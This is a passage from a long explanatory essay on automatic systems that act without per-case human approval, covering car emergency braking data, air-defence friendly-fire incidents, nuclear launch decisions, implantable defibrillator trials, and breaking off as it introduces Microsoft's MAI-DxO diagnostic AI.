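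According to the 2024 rule, NHTSA considered two alternatives to the track tests, which were requiring manufacturers to document their development process and requiring cars to store data. The final standard contains neither. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety and others had argued that a performance test was sounder than paperwork, and they were probably right about the documentation. Leaving out the data requirement is a greater loss, because a record of each time a car braked by itself, and of what its sensors had detected, could have shown how common false braking is.

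Without such records, the agency depends largely on complaints. NHTSA holds manufacturers responsible for false braking whether or not their cars pass the tests. It says it may treat excessive false braking as a safety defect, and promises to keep monitoring drivers' reports. Complaints can help identify a bad model, but they can't show the rate of false braking, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported or how far the cars had travelled. A driver hit from behind may not realise that the car had braked by itself.

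### What happened on real roads

The largest study of automatic braking comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), through which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, does the analysis. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combined nine manufacturers' records of the equipment on 98 million vehicles with police reports of crashes in 16 states. The vehicles came from model years 2015 to 2023. Those with automatic braking had fewer crashes of the kinds it is meant to prevent:

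| Crash | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Running into the vehicle ahead | 49.1% | 48.5% to 49.7% |
| The same, with moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8% to 56.8% |
| The same, with fatal or serious injury | 41.8% | 36.2% to 46.9% |
| Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, with any injury | 8.5% | 3.6% to 13.2% |
| The same, with fatal or serious injury | 10.0% | 1.5% to 17.8% |

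PARTS says high speeds and impaired drivers may explain the smaller effect on the worst rear-end crashes. Its data included too few deaths to estimate the effect on fatal crashes alone. Newer systems reduced rear-end crashes more, by 51.6% for model years 2021 to 2023 compared with 45.5% for 2015 to 2017.

The result for pedestrians is disappointing, particularly as IIHS had estimated a reduction of 25 to 27%. Darkness may be part of the reason, since few systems passed the institute's night tests, but PARTS had data on too few pedestrian crashes to tell whether light made a difference.

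In rear-end crashes, automatic braking helped less when the driver was older, the road curved or the surface was not dry. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (August 2026) examined these conditions more closely and found that vehicles with automatic braking made up an unusually large share of those that ran into another from behind when the driver was older, on curved roads, and on snow and other slippery surfaces. This association does not measure how well the systems work in those conditions. The track tests in Standard No. 127 would not reveal a weakness on bends or snow, because they all take place on a dry, straight road.

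None of the data show whether the driver had switched the system off, so the 49.1% is the effect of having the system in the car, whether or not it was on. The data also don't show whether the system braked before a crash or never reacted, since a police report would look the same in either case.

### The crash that false braking would cause

PARTS did not know how far most of these vehicles had been driven, so it could not calculate crashes per mile. Instead, it estimated how much each group of cars was on the road by counting crashes that the equipment should not affect, a method called quasi-induced exposure. It counted cars struck from behind, because a car that travels twice as far should get hit from behind roughly twice as often, whether or not it can brake by itself.

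The calculation takes the number of cars that ran into the vehicle ahead and divides it by the number that another vehicle hit from behind. It does this separately for cars with and without automatic braking, then compares the two:

odds ratio = (striking / struck, with the system) / (striking / struck, without it)

The reduction is 1 minus the odds ratio. An earlier and smaller study, PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025), includes the raw counts. Among vehicles with automatic braking, 6,104 ran into another vehicle and 25,925 were hit from behind, a ratio of 0.235. Among vehicles without it, the counts were 5,213 and 10,502, a ratio of 0.496. The odds ratio is 0.47, a 53% reduction before adjustment. Adjusting for model year, state, calendar year and whether the vehicle belonged to a fleet lowers the reduction to 48%.

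But false braking can get a car hit from behind, which would add crashes to the group that is supposed to be unaffected and make the system look better than it is. Suppose automatic braking prevents 45% of crashes into the vehicle ahead but makes the car 8% more likely to be struck from behind. The odds ratio is then 0.55/1.08, or 0.51, and the study reports a reduction of 49% instead of 45%.

The harm behind those four percentage points would be considerable. Before any adjustment, vehicles without automatic braking in the smaller study ran into another vehicle about 0.22 times per million miles and were hit from behind about 0.44 times. Preventing 45% of the first kind of crash saves 0.10 crashes per million miles, while an 8% increase in the second kind adds 0.035. That increase would cancel more than a third of the benefit, yet the published figure would have gone up.

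PARTS carried out the smaller study partly to check for this. Manufacturers supplied mileage for 8.6 million small SUVs and pickups, so the study could count crashes per mile without a control group. Vehicles with automatic braking ran into other vehicles 50% less often per mile, with a confidence interval of 47% to 53%. The main benefit therefore does not depend on the doubtful control-group method.

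In the same data, vehicles with automatic braking had 6% fewer crashes from behind, with an interval of 1% to 10%, the opposite of the hypothetical increase. If the 6% applied to all cars, the true reduction in the larger study would be about 52% instead of 49.1%. An analysis that treated each vehicle separately gave a wider interval, from 3% more crashes to 14% fewer. PARTS also cites a study of pickups that found fewer crashes from behind, measured by years of registration instead of miles.

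The check makes a large hidden harm unlikely, at least in small SUVs and pickups, but it is weaker evidence that false braking causes no crashes. Vehicles with automatic braking had 12% fewer crashes from behind before adjustment, and adjusting for four factors halved that difference. PARTS could not adjust for the driver's age, the type of road or the time of day, because it had no mileage data for them. If people with automatic braking would have had 10% fewer such crashes even without it, and false braking then raised their risk by 4%, the study would still have found about 6% fewer. Each percentage point corresponds to roughly 260 crashes in the data, so the study could have missed several hundred crashes caused by false braking.

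In these vehicles, automatic braking still clearly prevents more crashes than it causes. Halving crashes into the vehicle ahead prevents about 0.11 crashes per million miles, and crashes from behind would have to rise by a quarter to cancel that benefit. Such a rise is far outside PARTS's intervals. However, this comparison counts all crashes equally, and nobody has established whether crashes caused by false braking are worse than average, as they might be on a motorway.

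The comparison leaves out some kinds of harm. PARTS counted only rear-end crashes between two vehicles, so its control group would not include a pile-up after a false stop, or a passenger hurt when the car brakes sharply and hits nothing.

Comparing cars with and without automatic braking is also getting harder. By model year 2020, so few cars lacked the system that PARTS had to estimate how such cars would have fared by extending a trend from cars built between 2015 and 2019. Once every new car has the system, researchers will have no similar cars without it to compare, and they will need another way to find out how many crashes it causes.

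### The 2026 proposals

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The title of its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, is misleading because the extension is a proposal with a 60-day comment period. The 2029 deadline stands unless the agency adopts a final rule.

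Jonathan Morrison, the head of the agency, said that the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". Preliminary tests had found that model year 2025 cars could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. In 2024 the agency had thought that many manufacturers were very close to meeting the standard. The carmakers' forecast has been more accurate than the regulator's on this point, although a company that expects a deadline to be postponed has less reason to hurry.

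The agency also asked the public and the industry for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. By then it had decided that drivers should not be able to switch the system off, and most new cars had been able to brake by themselves for years. The agency could still use the answers to change the standard, for example by limiting how often a car may brake falsely, but only if manufacturers have kept the records and are willing to share them.

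In June 2026 NHTSA separately proposed to drop the requirement for a brake pedal in some self-driving vehicles. Without a pedal, a rider who saw an obstacle that the sensors had missed could not brake for it, as the driver of an ordinary car can.

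## Automatic fire in air defence, and its refusal in nuclear launch

An air defence system that fires for no reason may destroy an aircraft with people on board, a more serious error than a car braking for no reason and being hit from behind. Armed forces accept that risk because missiles can arrive faster than a crew can deal with them one at a time. Governments have so far kept nuclear launch decisions with people, although a nuclear attack would also leave only minutes to respond and would kill far more people.

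### How a ship can fire without an order for each target

Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun with its own radar, and many warships carry it as their last defence. The crew allows it to fire by switching on automatic mode. The gun then searches for fast objects heading towards the ship, picks one, fires, corrects its aim and stops when the target is gone.

Aegis, the combat system on US cruisers and destroyers, connects a powerful radar to long-range interceptor missiles. The crew can approve each launch themselves, or they can set criteria in advance, such as a target's speed, height and direction, and let the system fire at whatever meets them. Patriot, the US Army's mobile system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, offers a similar choice. In its automatic mode, the computer fires unless the operator stops it, which is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

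A ship's time budget starts when a missile comes over the horizon. A radar can see it from a distance of roughly

d = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂),

where d is in kilometres, and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. For a radar 20 metres above the water and a missile flying at 5 metres, d is about 28 kilometres.

| | Subsonic missile, 300 m/s | Supersonic missile, 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
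| Time from horizon to ship | 92 s | 32 s |
| Time per missile if eight arrive together | 11.5 s | 4 s |
| Time to cover the last 1.5 km, roughly Phalanx's range | 5 s | 1.8 s |

An officer can approve a single shot in 92 seconds, so a lone subsonic missile doesn't require automatic fire. The case for automatic fire is much stronger when missiles are supersonic, when several arrive together, or when the radar detects one late against the waves. The defenders also have to fire early enough for their interceptor to meet the missile at a safe distance, which leaves less time to decide.

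In May 1987 two missiles from an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. The crew had left the ship's automatic Phalanx gun in standby, and it never fired. In January 2024 the Phalanx on the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a missile from Yemen's Houthi forces about a mile from the ship. A subsonic missile covers that distance in around five seconds.

Automatic fire has also hit friendly forces. During the 1991 Gulf War, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released as a decoy, and some of the rounds struck the Missouri. Requiring human approval doesn't always prevent mistakes either. In July 1988 the captain of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes ordered his crew to fire at an airliner that he believed was an Iranian fighter descending towards the ship, and all 290 people on board the airliner died.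 The Aegis data showed it climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending.

### What the Pentagon exempts from senior review

Directive 3000.09 is the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon, as War on the Rocks points out. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but they do not necessarily have to approve each target.

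A new autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from three again before fielding. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023) exempts some defensive weapons from both reviews. An operator must supervise an exempt weapon, and its targets must be "materiel", meaning equipment and not people. The weapon must also provide local defence against "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks", either on an installation with personnel or on a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board. A saturation attack sends more weapons at once than the defenders can handle individually.

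The exemption removes the senior reviews, but the weapon must still pass realistic tests, and operators must still have a clear way to switch its functions off. Under the policy, lack of time therefore justifies less scrutiny of the design as well as less control over each shot. This seems backwards at first, since designers can take years over a weapon that has to act in seconds. One defence is that these weapons have a long record and a narrow task. Another is that a missile flying at a ship is easier to recognise than most targets.

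The 2023 text also extends the exemption beyond emergencies. The Department of Defense had earlier limited it to manned installations and platforms. The current wording adds a paragraph on operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels. That paragraph doesn't mention time-critical attacks, so a weapon can qualify without a shortage of time, even if nobody is aboard the vehicle it protects. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the change makes an armed robot easier to develop. The limit to materiel doesn't fully protect people either, because an aircraft counts as equipment but can still have a crew.

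A reissued directive may supersede the 2023 text. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, a deadline that fell in early September, and a review every year after that.

### The Tornado over Kuwait

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

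The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Tornado had just begun its descent when the Patriot's computer showed a symbol coming straight at the battery. The symbol was for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew sent an identification signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically with a code. They got no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

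Several things had gone wrong by then. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in use around the world and were so broad that an ordinary descent matched them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery couldn't use a second, unencrypted identification mode that all coalition aircraft used, because it didn't have the codes loaded. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew talked to headquarters through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace picture.

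The crew had about one minute to decide, far longer than the fraction of a second in which a car must brake. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. The designers of Auto GCAS, by contrast, made their system wait until the last moment.

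According to the inquiry, the crew launched the missile, and the "autonomous mode" that FlightGlobal reported meant only that the battery was working without its normal links to headquarters. So people did review the decision to fire, but the review failed because they had little information except the computer's own classification and an unanswered signal.

### The F/A-18 ten days later

On 2 April a Patriot shot down an F/A-18 returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy (The Register, 2004). This time the computer had misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

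Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on the first version of Directive 3000.09, reconstructs the event in his book *Army of None* (2018). By the time it happened, Patriot units were keeping their launchers on standby, which prevented the computer from firing them. When a ballistic missile seemed to be approaching, headquarters told a battery to bring its launchers to ready. The officers meant only to prepare for a decision on whether to fire, but the system was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

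The standby setting was supposed to give people more control after the Tornado was shot down. It did so until someone changed the setting without considering what the computer would do next. In the Tornado case, the crew had about a minute to object, but in Scharre's account of the F/A-18, there was almost no chance to object once the launchers were ready.

### What the US review concluded

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, judged Patriot's performance in Iraq "a substantial success" overall. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. None of the missiles killed anyone or caused damage.

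The Board found three main shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents. The encrypted identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air defence units did not share enough information. Patriot's "largely automatic" operating method suited heavy missile attacks better than the war the crews were fighting. In 30 days coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile that Patriots engaged. Up to 60 or so Patriot units were watching, which created millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, so even a very small error rate could produce a few shootdowns.

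Patriot batteries are known to have fired at nine real missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 82% of these targets were missiles. Suppose a false firing kills two people and a missile that gets through kills ten. Firing then loses fewer lives on average whenever the probability that the target is a missile is above 2/12, or 17%. Since 82% is well above that threshold, firing at everything the computer classed as hostile looks right on average.

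But the average combines two kinds of target, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles. Neither the British summary nor the Board's mentions any Iraqi anti-radiation missile, and the only shot they describe in that category was a mistake. In the third friendly-fire incident, a US F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot radar for an enemy one and fired an anti-radiation missile at it. Tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles would probably have saved the Tornado and reduced protection very little, whereas tighter criteria for ballistic missiles might have let a real one through.

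Patriot's own shots killed three people, so the system saved lives overall if the nine missiles would otherwise have killed more than three. It probably did, since a single Iraqi missile killed 28 US soldiers in Saudi Arabia in 1991, though the missiles of 2003 were smaller. The public knows more about the harm Patriot caused than about any harm from Auto GCAS, partly because a missing aircraft is much harder to overlook than an unnecessary pull-up. But near misses are easier to overlook, and the Board's full report is classified.

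The Board called for more operator oversight and control of Patriot's major actions, supported by new software, displays and training. It did not ask the Army to give up automatic engagement. The British commander who reviewed the inquiry wanted crews to check their identification equipment with a controller after take-off, and the Tornado's cockpit to warn of every kind of failure in that equipment. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations. The US military has since replaced the encrypted identification mode that failed in Iraq.

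Giving people more control has not ended these accidents. On 22 December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier it was escorting in the Red Sea, after its crew mistook the aircraft for an incoming missile. Both aviators ejected and survived. A second missile narrowly missed another F/A-18. The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, found that the captain was wrong to fire, given all the information available to him. It also criticised the ship's training with the rest of the carrier group and the equipment for identifying aircraft and sharing radar data. Most of these weaknesses resemble those of 2003, but here a person decided to fire.

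### False alarms in 1979 and 1983

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine close to the coast may take 10 to 15. After sensors detect a launch and officers assess the warning, a president might have less than ten minutes to decide whether to fire land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them. Strategists call firing before the warheads arrive "launch on warning".

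On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian warning centre, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars, found no sign of missiles and called off the alert within minutes. The false warning came from data simulating an attack, which had got into the live computer system. The following June, a faulty chip worth less than a dollar caused further false warnings, and bomber crews started their engines.

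On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one US missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He reported it as a false alarm because he reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He later said he had thought the chances that the warning was real were about even. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as rocket flames. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have doubted the warning even if he had passed it on as real.

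These cases are weaker evidence for human judgement than they may seem. In 1979 a computer programmed to compare the sensors directly would have found the same contradiction the officers did. Petrov's case is stronger, because his reasoning about the number of missiles depended on knowing how a war would probably start, which nobody had programmed into the warning system. The cases people can study are also biased towards those in which officers judged correctly, because if an officer had believed a false alarm and a nuclear war had followed, few historians might have survived to record it.

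### What is known about Perimeter

As far as is known, the Soviet Union came closer to automatic nuclear retaliation than any other state. Its Perimeter system, which became operational in 1985, was meant to guarantee a response if an attack killed the leadership. Bruce Blair, an American nuclear expert, described it publicly in 1993. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes it in detail, drawing on interviews with people who had worked on Soviet command systems.

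According to those accounts, the leadership would switch Perimeter on in a crisis. If the system then detected signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and could not communicate with the high command, launch authority would pass to a small group of officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly across the country and transmit the launch order to the surviving missiles. Soviet designers considered a version without the officers, but the leadership did not adopt it.

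The best evidence indicates that people still had a part in the last step before a Perimeter launch, although the system is often described as a machine that could end the world by itself. It may have made a mistaken launch less likely, since leaders who were sure of retaliation had less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. The evidence comes mainly from former insiders, and outsiders cannot inspect how the system works today. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter still existed and was on duty.

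### What the nuclear states have promised

The United States said in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that it would keep a human involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar commitment that year. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time China had joined the United States in saying so. The short statement set out no definitions or means of verification. Russia has not made a comparable commitment.

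In September 2022, North Korea passed a law that provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. This may mean that officers would carry out standing orders. There is no public evidence of a computer that could launch the missiles.

These are mostly political statements that a later government could drop, but the United States has begun to put its own into law. In December 2024 Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision. The Senate Armed Services Committee's June 2026 draft of the annual defence bill goes further and would prohibit using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

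The same draft largely endorses autonomous conventional weapons and urges the Pentagon to make the most of them. It would also require those weapons to record how they select targets, and would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository could show how often automatic defences come close to firing on friendly forces, which the published reports on Patriot do not show.

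### Does the cost of a false launch explain the difference?

A mistaken Patriot launch can kill the crew of an aircraft, while a mistaken nuclear launch could start a war that kills hundreds of millions of people. The threshold rule requires comparing those deaths with the harm that launching could still prevent.

An interceptor that hits its missile saves the people below, but launching nuclear missiles does not stop warheads already in flight. It might destroy some weapons the enemy has not yet fired, but it would also invite further attacks. If a false launch would kill 100 times as many people as a justified one would save, the probability that the attack is real must exceed about 99% to justify launching, compared with 17% in the Patriot example.

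It is also very hard to become 99% sure of something so rare. If the chance of a surprise attack on a given day is one in a million, and a warning system produces one convincing false alarm a year, any particular alarm has about a 0.04% chance of being real. A second sensor that would wrongly confirm one false alarm in 1,000 raises this to about 27%, and a third sensor of the same quality raises it to more than 99%. But these increases assume that the sensors fail independently. In 1979 the false data entered the computers behind the displays, so several command centres saw the same imaginary attack.

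This explanation fits the evidence well, but lack of time could explain much of it too. Ten minutes is very little time to decide on a nuclear war, but it is enough to telephone a radar station, which nobody could do in the five seconds a missile takes to cross Phalanx's range. Air defence and nuclear launch differ in both the time available and the consequences of error, so comparing them can't cleanly separate the two explanations.

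Governments responded to the shortage of time by putting nuclear weapons on submarines that an enemy would struggle to find, and by building airborne command posts, so that they could absorb an attack and still retaliate. Both measures make waiting less dangerous. A ship's crew has no such option, because waiting may mean losing the ship.

One argument for automation is deterrence. An enemy who knows that retaliation is certain has less reason to attack, and automation removes the risk that someone will lose their nerve. This helps to explain Perimeter and North Korea's law, since both states feared an attack that would kill their leaders before they could respond. That fear lowers the threshold for launching because it makes holding back more dangerous. But the Soviet leadership kept officers in the last step, even though leaving them out would have made retaliation more certain. Fear of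 a mistaken launch can explain that choice, whereas fear of losing the leadership can't.

A more serious rival explanation is that leaders may want to keep political control of a decision this large, and would refuse to give it to a machine or a general even if warning systems never made a mistake. The United States fits many nuclear weapons with electronic locks that stop its own troops from arming them without a code, which suggests that distrust of computers is not the main motive.

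President Dwight Eisenhower's choices in the 1950s do not fit that view so well. He authorised some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons against attacking aircraft, when bombers might have got through before anyone could reach him. He also let a few commanders retaliate in certain emergencies if they could not contact him. He delegated these decisions because waiting looked too dangerous, but he gave them to people rather than automatic systems, probably to keep political control.

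The Patriot review is a cleaner test than any comparison with nuclear weapons. The Board asked for more operator control even though missiles had not become slower or less deadly. Its reason was that there were thousands of friendly flights for each real target, so false interventions were a much larger part of the problem than the designers had allowed for. The Board based its argument on this ratio, though the deaths of three allied aviators surely made the Army more willing to listen.

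Requiring a person to make the launch decision also does not restrict where that person gets information. The Senate committee's draft would not prohibit AI from helping to choose nuclear targets. The Arms Control Association reports that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed such a ban in a separate bill in June 2026. People decided to fire on the Tornado, killing its crew, because a computer had misidentified the aircraft as a missile and they had a minute to decide. A president whose evidence came from a single AI system would have a few more minutes but would rely on that system in much the same way.

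## Medicine: automatic defibrillators and diagnostic AI

A person whose heart has stopped pumping can't consider a warning, as a ship's captain or a president can, so an implanted defibrillator shocks the heart automatically. Surgeons place it under the skin, usually below the collarbone, and run a wire into the heart. Its main purpose is to stop ventricular fibrillation, in which the lower chambers quiver instead of pumping. The person usually passes out within about ten seconds, and the chance of survival falls by 7 to 10% for every minute without a shock. That leaves far more time to act than a driver has, but the patient is unconscious, and somebody else with a defibrillator is rarely close enough.

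A wearable version, for people whose risk may be temporary, gives the patient a chance to respond before it delivers a shock. *Sudden cardiac death while waiting* describes a vest that vibrates, flashes and sounds an alarm when it detects a dangerous rhythm. A conscious patient can delay the shock by pressing a button, and the vest delivers it if nobody does. *False Alarms in Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillators* gives a response time of 25 seconds for fibrillation. Acting unless a person intervenes in time is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, though here the button is also a test of whether the patient is awake.

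The implant has no such button. Doctors can turn its treatments off, and a magnet held over most models suspends the shocks, but a patient at home cannot override the device.

### How the device recognises a dangerous rhythm

The device measures the time between heartbeats, which is 0.3 seconds at 200 beats a minute. It starts treatment only if the heart beats faster than a set rate for a set time. A fast heartbeat can be harmless, so Fleeman and Aleong (2019), in *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*, describe further checks:

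| Check | Suggests a dangerous rhythm | Suggests a less dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | The rate jumps suddenly | The rate climbs gradually, as in exercise |
| Regularity | The beats are evenly spaced | The beats are irregular |
| Waveform | The signal differs from a normal beat | The signal matches a normal beat |
| Chambers (needs a second lead) | The lower chambers beat faster than the upper ones | The upper chambers beat at least as fast |

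One manufacturer's device stores a template of the patient's normal beat and does not deliver a shock if at least three of the last eight beats match it. Doctors can set how closely a beat must match, and the usual threshold is 70%. A lower setting prevents more unnecessary shocks but makes the device more likely to miss a dangerous rhythm.

Each check has exceptions. The irregular rhythm of atrial fibrillation, a common disorder of the upper chambers, looks more regular when it is very fast, and some dangerous rhythms begin gradually during exercise. At the highest heart rates, devices typically skip the checks and treat. The threshold rule supports this, because ventricular fibrillation is more likely at such rates and is usually fatal if untreated.

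For ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that begins in the heart's lower chambers but may still pump some blood, the device can first try pacing. It sends a burst of small, painless pulses to interrupt the rhythm, and gives a shock if they fail. Pacing can also speed up the rhythm, which happened in 2 to 4% of cases in an early study, according to *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies* (Leong, Arnold and Whinnett, 2024).

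### Survival trials that count every death

Researchers tested defibrillators by randomly assigning patients to receive one or not, then counting deaths from any cause, including those caused by the device or the operation to implant it. The published record of Auto GCAS contains no comparable figure, and comparisons of cars with and without automatic braking had to rely on statistical adjustment rather than random assignment.

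The first large trials enrolled people who had already survived a cardiac arrest or a similarly dangerous rhythm. Leong and colleagues cite a combined analysis of three of them, in which defibrillators reduced deaths by 28% compared with drugs.

Later trials enrolled people who had a weak heart but had not yet had an arrest. *Use of Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillators for Primary Prevention of Sudden Cardiac Death* reports a 31% reduction in the risk of death in MADIT-II, which followed 1,232 heart attack survivors for an average of 20 months. Leong and colleagues put the reduction at 35%. The largest trial, reported in *Amiodarone or an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator for congestive heart failure* (2005), assigned 2,521 patients with heart failure to a defibrillator, a drug or a placebo. After five years, about 29% of the defibrillator group had died, compared with 36% of the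 placebo group, so about 14 people needed a device for five years to prevent one death. The risk ratio, accounting for length of follow-up, was roughly 0.77.

Implantable defibrillators do not help everyone with a weak heart. Two trials in people who had just had a heart attack found no reduction in deaths. The DANISH trial followed 1,116 patients whose heart failure did not come from blocked arteries. Deaths from dangerous rhythms fell by three percentage points, but total deaths did not fall significantly, partly because many patients died of other causes. In *Implantable Defibrillators*, Peigh and Knight (2025) call for new trials because drugs for heart failure have improved since the trials that established the benefit. Better drugs leave fewer deaths for the device to prevent, while the risk of infection and unnecessary shocks remains.

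### Shocks for people in no danger

Cardiologists call a false intervention an "inappropriate shock". It is painful and frightening, and the patient is often fully awake. The usual cause is a fast rhythm from the heart's upper chambers that the device misclassifies as a dangerous one.

A damaged lead can also produce electrical noise that looks like fibrillation, so the device may repeatedly shock a heart that is beating normally. This is a new kind of failure, similar to the false reading from a single sensor that triggered MCAS. Lead failures become more common as leads age, and reached about 20% after ten years in one study that Leong and colleagues cite.

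An implanted defibrillator stores the heart's electrical signal from each episode, so a doctor can later judge whether the shock was necessary. This lets researchers measure how common false interventions are, which nobody can say with confidence about automatic braking. Fleeman and Aleong report that 13 to 17% of patients in the big trials of the early 2000s received an inappropriate shock. They also cite an analysis of 16 trials published between 2002 and 2015, in which the rate averaged 6.4% a year and fell over time. Leong and colleagues put the recent average at 1.73% a year for devices with a lead inside the heart, or nearly 9% over five years. They consider that a low estimate, because doctors look after trial patients unusually well and most of the studies ended before many leads had begun to fail.

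Remote monitoring can catch some faults before they do harm. In one trial that Fleeman and Aleong describe, 5% of patients whose devices sent data to the clinic received an inappropriate shock over 27 months, compared with 10.4% of those who only visited the clinic every six months.

Missed interventions are harder to find because the patient may die. Fibrillation sometimes produces signals so weak and erratic that the device does not count enough fast beats. Leong and colleagues report that an autopsy study attributed 6.4% of deaths among people with defibrillators to a failure to treat fibrillation. In a separate series of such failures, every device was working normally, and in 90% of cases the rhythm had not met the device's programmed criteria.

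### What happened when the devices waited longer

Until about 2012, doctors generally set defibrillators to act quickly. The MADIT-RIT trial tested this practice by randomly assigning 1,500 patients to one of three settings.

| | Conventional | High rate | Longer delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170–199 beats a minute | Treat after 2.5 s | Record only | Treat after 60 s |
| 200–249 beats a minute | Treat after 1 s | Treat after 2.5 s | Treat after 12 s |
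| 250 or more | Treat after 1 s | Treat after 2.5 s | Treat after 2.5 s |
| Patients with unnecessary treatment | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Deaths | 34 of 514 (6.6%) | 16 of 500 (3.2%) | 21 of 486 (4.3%) |

The high-rate setting reduced the risk of a first unnecessary treatment by 79% over an average of 1.4 years. Fleeman and Aleong apply that figure to shocks, but it also covers pacing, which made up most of the unnecessary treatments.

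Treatments for dangerous rhythms also became less common, and patients were no worse off. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) points out that this suggests many of the slower episodes stop by themselves. Under conventional settings, a device would treat such an episode within seconds and appear to have saved the patient. Counting successful treatments would therefore have made the conventional settings look better.

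Unexpectedly, the risk of death was 55% lower with the high-rate setting than with the conventional one (confidence interval 15% to 76%). The reduction with the longer delay could have been due to chance. If the result is right, the conventional setting was causing deaths that nobody had attributed to the device. The College called the findings hypothesis-generating and raised the possibility that pacing itself does harm.

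Other evidence makes this less certain. In one study that Fleeman and Aleong cite, patients who received shocks because of atrial fibrillation were more likely to die, but those who received them because of a broken lead were not. If the shocks themselves killed patients, shocks caused by a broken lead should have been just as dangerous. A later analysis of five trials, which Leong and colleagues describe, found that inappropriate shocks and pacing did not independently predict death. Unlike MADIT-RIT, though, these studies did not assign treatment at random. Leong and colleagues also cite combined analyses of randomised trials, which found fewer deaths and no increase in fainting with longer waits.

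Cardiovascular Business' *AHA* quotes an editorial in which the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff urged doctors to make devices wait for certainty instead of favouring speed. The designers of Auto GCAS had reached a similar conclusion about the F-16. The defibrillator still acts without asking anyone, but doctors had overestimated how quickly it needed to act. Many doctors have since adopted longer waits. *Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators in Children* reports that 22% of the patients had inappropriate shocks, but that the number fell sharply after doctors introduced higher limits and longer waits in 2013 and 2014.

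### Microsoft's test of AI diagnosis

A doctor usually has minutes or days to check an AI's diagnosis, so speed is rarely a reason to remove the check. The argument for removing it is that the AI may be more accurate than the doctor.

On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that works through a case step by step. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI's account of an earlier version, describes how the system makes a language model act as a panel of doctors. The panel can ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis, and it checks the cost and its own reasoning before going further.

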